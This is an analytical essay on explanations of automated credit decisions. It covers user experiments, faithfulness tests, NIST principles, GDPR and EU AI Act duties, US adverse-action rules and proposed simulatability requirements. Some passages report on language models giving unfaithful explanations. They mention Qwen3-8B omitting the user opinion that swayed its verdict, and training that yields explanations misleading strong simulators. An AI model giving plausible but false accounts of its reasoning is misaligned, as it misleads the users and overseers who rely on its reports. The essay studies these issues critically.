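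The people who use a system may not want a candid explanation either. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which participants played loan officers and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. About 80 per cent chose to see an AI's risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation of the scores when offered one. Participants who earned more if loans were repaid were more likely than others to choose to see the scores, but also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. This difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information. These participants apparently avoided explanations that might have made them uncomfortable with a profitable choice.

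Chan also found that people undervalue explanations that would help them catch an AI's mistakes. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether an AI had rated a loan as high-risk because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They then learned that the borrower had spent that time studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would probably be wrong. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent, and it rose only when the researchers took them through the reasoning. A designer who built only the explanations users asked for might therefore leave out some of the most useful ones.

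Training could give language models a similar bias. Developers train these models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. If people favour explanations that sound good, the models may learn to write plausible accounts whether or not they are faithful. The experiments with films and cars don't show that this happens, because they measured what people like, not what models learn from it. Researchers could test this directly by comparing a model's explanations before and after this training to see whether people's approval rose while the simulatability gain stayed the same or fell.

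### When one reason does both jobs

A designer can often avoid the choice by giving a reason that is true and specific. For example, a bank could tell its loan officers, "The system often misreads self-employed applicants' income, so please check it before refusing them." Officers can use this to predict mistakes, and the bank can use it to defend its procedure, because it shows that someone checks the cases the system handles badly.

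Some evidence suggests that people appreciate this kind of candour. *Why should I not follow you?* (2020) describes an experiment in which 31 students saw smartphone recommendations, first with a reason in favour and then with reasons for and against. The researchers had expected that reasons against might make the recommendations less persuasive, but one student wrote that recommendations with both were fairer and could influence them more, because they didn't feel misled. This is only one comment, and every student saw the one-sided version first, but it is consistent with some people's doubts about cameras with no bad reviews.

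Candour works for the bank because it has a sensible procedure to describe. If it knew about the problem with self-employed applicants and did nothing, the same admission would count against it. A bank whose system refuses everyone from the estate is in a worse position, because it could seem to justify its decisions only by hiding the real rule. The designer should change the system, since rewording the explanation can't solve this. Prediction and justification therefore conflict most when the decision is hard to defend.

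### Separate explanations for the officer and the applicant

A designer can also avoid the choice by giving different people different explanations, so that each one has fewer functions. The bank could put a warning on the officer's screen and send the applicant a letter stating the rule about debt and its purpose.

The two explanations still have to fit together. Suppose the applicant whose debt payments came to 46 per cent of her income is self-employed. She pays £920 a month, and the system recorded her monthly income as £2,000. She earns £2,600, so the correct figure is about 35 per cent, under the bank's limit of 40. If her letter contains only the percentage and a paragraph about responsible lending, she may believe she can't afford the loan. The warning that would have helped her is on the officer's screen, which she will never see. If the letter also gives the income the system used,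 she can spot the mistake.

Separate explanations also make it easier for an organisation to tell its staff the truth while only reassuring its customers. The bank could give its officers the real rule about the estate and give applicants a more acceptable one about length of residence. One safeguard would be to test both explanations against the same decisions, including altered files in which only the length of residence or only the address changes.

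A designer can also put a short explanation on the first screen and let people open a longer one. This saves space, but many people will never open the longer version. In Chan's experiment, fewer than half of the people who had the choice opened it. The first screen should therefore include whatever an officer needs to catch a mistake.

In the worked example, the system's files record who is self-employed, so the bank can show the warning beside those 200 files in every 1,000 and use the same space on the other 800 to give the reason for the decision. Showing the warning only on those files also makes officers less likely to start doubting the system's decisions about salaried applicants, but it can't cover failures the bank hasn't found.

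## What requirements on explanation quality have been proposed, and can they be checked?

Standards bodies, legislators, courts and researchers have proposed minimum requirements for explanations because a bank that knows where its system fails may prefer to reassure its officers rather than warn them. Few of these requirements would make anyone test whether explanations help people predict a system's behaviour, and a bank could meet some of them with explanations that only justify its decisions.

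### NIST's four principles

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement standards, published four principles for explainable AI:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- Meaningfulness: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
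- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principles are voluntary and set no pass marks. "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" arguably satisfies the first two, because it gives a reason of sorts that anyone can understand. The accuracy principle amounts to faithfulness, so it rules out invented reasons. But an accurate explanation may not help people anticipate a system's behaviour, since people who saw the exact weights of a model that sorted hotel reviews still could not predict its output. A loan officer would probably gain most from the fourth principle, because a system that declines to assess unfamiliar files shows her which ones need her own judgement.

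An auditor can check knowledge limits by giving the system unusual files and recording how often it declines to answer. Accuracy is harder to check, because the auditor needs to know how the system reached its output without relying on the explanation. One partial test is to randomise the numbers a model learned in training and see whether the explanations change. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues did this to image classifiers. Some explanation methods still highlighted much the same parts of the pictures, so their explanations could not have depended on what the classifiers had learned. A method that passes this test may still be inaccurate in other ways.

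NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists being explainable and interpretable among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It is voluntary too.

### Seven ways an explanation can be bad

In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) list seven faults of explanations rather than desirable qualities, and give an example of each from lending. They do not say how to test for each fault, but most of their examples suggest a way.

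| Fault | Example from Martens and colleagues | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Cites stable employment, which the model does not use | Change the employment history and see if the decision changes |
| Irrelevant | Cites every fact in the file, though most had no effect | Change the facts one at a time |
| Unstable | SHAP names different important facts when run twice | Run it twice |
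| Incoherent | Gives SHAP scores to an applicant with no technical training | Ask applicants to predict the decision on an altered file |
| Revealing | Discloses the bank's income threshold of $3,000 | Ask outsiders to reconstruct the rule from explanations |
| Unnecessary | Lists 100 facts when $200 more income would have been enough | Look for a shorter explanation that predicts as well |
| Cherry-picked | Cites income, job tenure and loan size, but not that a man would have been approved | Search for other changes that would have reversed the decision |

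The fifth fault conflicts with predictive value. The clerk's rule about debt payments helps the applicant plan because it discloses a threshold, but the same openness does harm in other settings. Martens and colleagues describe a credit card company that explains why it flagged a payment as suspicious, for instance because the amount was round. Fraudsters then learn to avoid round amounts. A requirement that explanations improve predictions would therefore need an exception for people who would use them to evade the system, though the company's own investigators would still need the explanations.

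Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. They warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation agrees with what she already believes. This standard is risky on its own because such an explanation could score highly on a test of fit. They call for objective measures of fit and for research on how often each fault occurs. They also support legal proposals to make developers tell regulators in advance about the risks of their explanations. A developer could comply by listing every conceivable risk, so a regulator would learn more from measured failure rates.

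### What a refused customer can demand in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her equal weight. An Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. She also could not have used this information to predict another score, because equal weights do not show which facts count in a person's favour.

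According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automatically assesses a customer's credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

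The court said it could be appropriate to tell a customer what would have changed the result, but it did not make this a fixed duty. This is the part of the ruling that helps most with prediction, since such information is close to the answer to one item in a counterfactual simulation test. The explanation must also describe what was "actually applied", which rules out a plausible invention. It must enable the customer to challenge the decision as well as understand it, so the ruling also supports a fair hearing.

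CK would still need a way to check whether the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the company give her the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which people got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether the company had treated similar people as it described. The European court's ruling did not include the expert's proposals.

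Such a list could contain other people's data, and the formula could be a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that objects on these grounds must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An official could therefore make a comparison that the customer could not. Without that comparison, the company could choose a true but misleading explanation, like the bank that mentions income but leaves out gender. Martens and colleagues warn that companies can do this while appearing to comply with AI regulations.

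The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A bank therefore can't avoid the duty by buying a score and following it. If a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the decision may fall outside the rule, but it could be hard to tell from the file whether she did.

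### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *EU AI Act* adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Three articles bear on explanations:

- Article 13 requires the supplier to give the bank instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, where appropriate, performance on particular groups.
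- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. The bank's officers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.
- Article 86 entitles a person whom a decision has seriously affected to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

Under Article 13, the warning about self-employed applicants belongs in the instructions, so this duty is the most likely to help officers anticipate mistakes. A regulator could check it by testing the system on different groups and comparing the results with the instructions. Article 14 is harder to check because an officer may finish a course on overreliance and still accept whatever the system recommends. A regulator would have to insert wrong recommendations into her work and count how many she caught. A bank might try to satisfy Article 86 with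 only "your income and your debts", which would give the applicant something to dispute but would not reveal the 40 per cent limit.

In July 2026 the EU published amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed much of this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, will apply to credit systems from 2 December 2027. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

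It is less clear whether Article 86 applies in practice yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Until December 2027, a refused applicant may have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

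The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office new ways to detect breaches. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Office can appoint independent experts, order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and fine companies that give misleading answers. These powers mainly cover systems whose developer, or another company in its group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms, so they are more likely to apply to a chatbot than to a bank's own credit model.

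### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender may not say only that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not score high enough.

The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, but they can be very short. Under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that her residence was too short. A letter giving only that reason helps her check her file for errors, but she can't learn from it how long she would have to wait before reapplying.

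A regulator can compare the letters with the lender's records. But if the lender uses a complex model, the stated reasons may come from an attribution method such as SHAP, which the regulator would also have to test. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, told lenders that they must still give specific reasons when they use a complex algorithm. That duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the bureau's guidance.

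### The case against after-the-fact reasons

All these laws assume that a company can find out why its system made a decision. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that it often can't when the model is complex. The usual methods use a second, simpler algorithm to approximate the model after it has produced its output. Several explanations may fit the same decision, and none of them has to be the reason for it. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and conclude that they often can't guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons or support judgements of blame.

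Nicholson Price, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2025, gives the example of a prisoner who is refused parole and given a plausible reason that may not be the real one. The prisoner then can't easily tell what to change before his next hearing. Price adds that people who compare their explanations may discover they were given different rules, and then trust the system less.

A reason can have some predictive value without being the real one, as Mayne and colleagues showed by swapping explanations between models. A bank could honestly offer an approximate rule if it said that the rule matches, say, 95 per cent of the system's decisions. Babic and Cohen's objection is stronger when the bank presents that rule as the reason for a particular refusal. Someone told only the false rule about length of residence would not know to blame the bank for refusing a whole estate.

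Lawmakers have wanted explanations to give the real reasons for a prediction. For example, Babic and Cohen cite a Canadian bill, C-27, that would have required "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) concludes from case studies that explanation techniques can be too complex, too uncertain or too restricted for the constraints of law and policy.

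### Models that people can read

Babic and Cohen's alternative is an interpretable model, simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few facts. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for such models in a 2019 article, which calls for using them in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. Afroogh and colleagues repeat one of her examples, in which an explanation method highlighted parts of a photograph of a dog to show why a classifier might label it a husky. The method highlighted almost exactly the same parts for the label "flute".

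This proposal is the easiest to check. If the bank publishes its rule, an auditor can apply it to past applications, and any decision that doesn't match is either a mistake or a breach. The applicant can check her own file the same way, and can also object to the rule itself, because no part of the decision is hidden.

A readable model can still be hard to predict, as the hotel-review model was, and adding features can make it harder. A law that required interpretable models would probably also have to limit their size or require a test with the people who will use them.

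Babic and Cohen concede that an interpretable model can be less accurate, and think it better to face that cost than to pretend that after-the-fact explanations remove it. Rudin disputes that the cost is usual. With Joanna Radin, she wrote an article called *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*

The fairest way to compare a complex model with a simple rule is by the final decisions people make with each. Suppose the model decides 82 per cent of loan applications correctly and the rule 80 per cent. In 1,000 applications, the model makes 180 mistakes and the rule 200. Suppose also that loan officers can follow the rule, so they correct 30 of its mistakes but only 5 of the model's. If they don't overturn any right decisions, the bank ends up with 170 mistakes using the rule and 175 using the model. If the model were right 85 per cent of the time, it would make 150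 mistakes, and 145 would remain after the same five corrections, 25 fewer than with the rule.

For some tasks, no simple model is available. A weighted sum of a few facts can rank loan applicants, but it can't answer open-ended questions or write a program. On Price's reading, Babic and Cohen want interpretable models where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, but accept less understanding in exchange for better performance elsewhere, perhaps including much of medicine.

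### Certifying the system instead

Afroogh and nearly 50 co-authors want to stop using after-the-fact explanations as a source of trust. They say that most such explanations have no performance guarantees and that researchers rarely test them properly. They also argue that if a second model completely and faithfully reproduces the first, the first was never opaque and needs no second model. If it doesn't, they say, a third model has to explain the gap between them, then a fourth, and so on.

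The second half of this argument is weak because a partial explanation can be useful before anyone has explained what is missing from it. The clerk's rule about debt is incomplete if the system also counts recent job changes, but it still predicts most decisions. The bank can measure how often the rule fails by comparing it with past files, without needing a third model.

They propose that experts in each field test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify its performance. They compare this to medicine, where patients take a drug without understanding how it works because they trust certified doctors and pharmacists. For AI agents that use other software, they want records of each action that nobody can secretly alter, since an explanation written afterwards may leave out steps.

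Certification would help officers anticipate mistakes if the experts reported results separately for different kinds of case. An inspector could detect a false claim by repeating the tests. Certification would help a refused applicant less, because a certificate showing that the system is right 85 per cent of the time gives her no grounds to argue that her case is among the 15 per cent it gets wrong.

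One of Afroogh and colleagues' own examples also shows why testers may need to know how a system works. Programs that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, were found to detect patterns in how hospitals worked instead of signs of the disease. A program like that might pass every test at one hospital and fail at another with different routines. Testers who knew what it relied on would know to test it at hospitals with different routines. Afroogh and colleagues accept this kind of technical study, but they don't want developers to present the results to users as explanations of the world.

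### What developers ask of their own models

Companies that make chatbots have written honesty rules that apply when a model states its reasons. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. OpenAI tells models in its Model Spec not to mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding something important.

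Both rules forbid a model from substituting a respectable reason for the one it knows is real, but they can't ensure that it knows the real reason. When Qwen3-8B failed to mention the user's opinion that had changed its verdict, it may not have known that the opinion was the cause. Users can't detect either problem from the wording of an answer. Developers can, by changing the input and checking whether the model still behaves as its stated reason implies. They could publish the failure rate with each model, because a rule about honesty shows only what the developer intends.

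### A requirement based on what people can predict

Regulators could set pass marks for the effects of explanations instead of their form. For example, a bank might have to show three things before using an explanation:

1. People who read the explanations predict the system's decisions better on held-out cases, meaning files whose explanations they have not seen. The normalised simulatability gain must reach a minimum.
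2. Explanations rarely turn a right prediction into a wrong one.
3. People who see explanations do not accept more of the system's wrong outputs than people who don't.

Researchers have already proposed most of the measurements. Mayne and colleagues proposed the normalised gain and counted highly misleading explanations, though they used both to study models, not to approve them. Hase and Bansal developed the controls for the first test, and experiments on overreliance routinely measure the third. But the pass marks and the idea of combining the three tests into one requirement are extrapolations from this research.

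An average gain can conceal a lot of harm, which is why the second test is necessary. Suppose people make 1,000 predictions about loan decisions and get 700 right without explanations. With explanations, they correct 140 of their 300 mistakes but get 50 of the other 700 wrong. They now have 790 right, so the normalised gain is 90/300, or 30 per cent. The harm is

misleading rate = right predictions that became wrong / predictions right without explanations = 50/700 ≈ 7 per cent

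If the ceiling were 5 per cent, the bank would fail despite the large gain. Some people change their answers for no reason, so a comparison group should predict twice without explanations to show how much of the 7 per cent is noise.

No research shows where to set the pass marks. A minimum gain of 20 per cent would have failed some of the models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, but nobody knows whether a gain of that size is enough for an applicant to plan around. Requiring a minimum gain would also unfairly penalise systems that people already understand. If applicants can predict 98 per cent of decisions from a published rule, further explanation can hardly help, and the bank should be able to pass the test on that accuracy alone.

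The third test needs the most people. Suppose users accept 36 per cent of wrong outputs when they see no explanation, and a regulator wants to rule out explanations raising that by more than 5 percentage points. If explanations make no difference, an experiment would need about 1,100 independent judgements of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out such an increase at the usual standard of evidence. Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment had fewer than 300 per group. A large bank could afford such a trial, but a small one might have to rely on its supplier's tests.

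Companies would also have reasons to look for ways round each test.

| Test | How to pass without good explanations | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum gain | Choose easy files, or make the task needlessly hard for people without explanations | The regulator chooses the files and designs both tasks |
| Minimum gain | Describe a stand-in for the real rule, such as length of residence | Include altered files that separate the stand-in from the real rule |
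| Ceiling on misleading explanations | Write explanations too vague to mislead anyone | Require a minimum gain on the same files |
| No increase in accepting wrong outputs | Make users suspicious of everything | Also measure how many right outputs they accept |
| No increase in accepting wrong outputs | Use only obvious mistakes in the trial | Use mistakes that the system made in real cases |

Language models could take the first two tests in place of people at much lower cost. But a developer who knew which model the regulator used could train its explanations to suit that model. Karvonen and colleagues' training produced explanations that suited weak simulators but misled strong ones. The regulator would need to change simulators without notice and repeat some of the tests with people. It would also have to retest after updates, because a pass applies only to the version tested.

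A bank could pass all three tests honestly without giving applicants a fair hearing. For example, it could openly announce that its system refused everyone from the estate. A resident would still want to know why her address should count against her, and to argue with someone who could change the decision. For many automated decisions, the GDPR gives people the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result. A regulator could check whether a bank respects these rights by sampling refusals the regulator knows were mistaken and counting how many the bank reversed when applicants complained.
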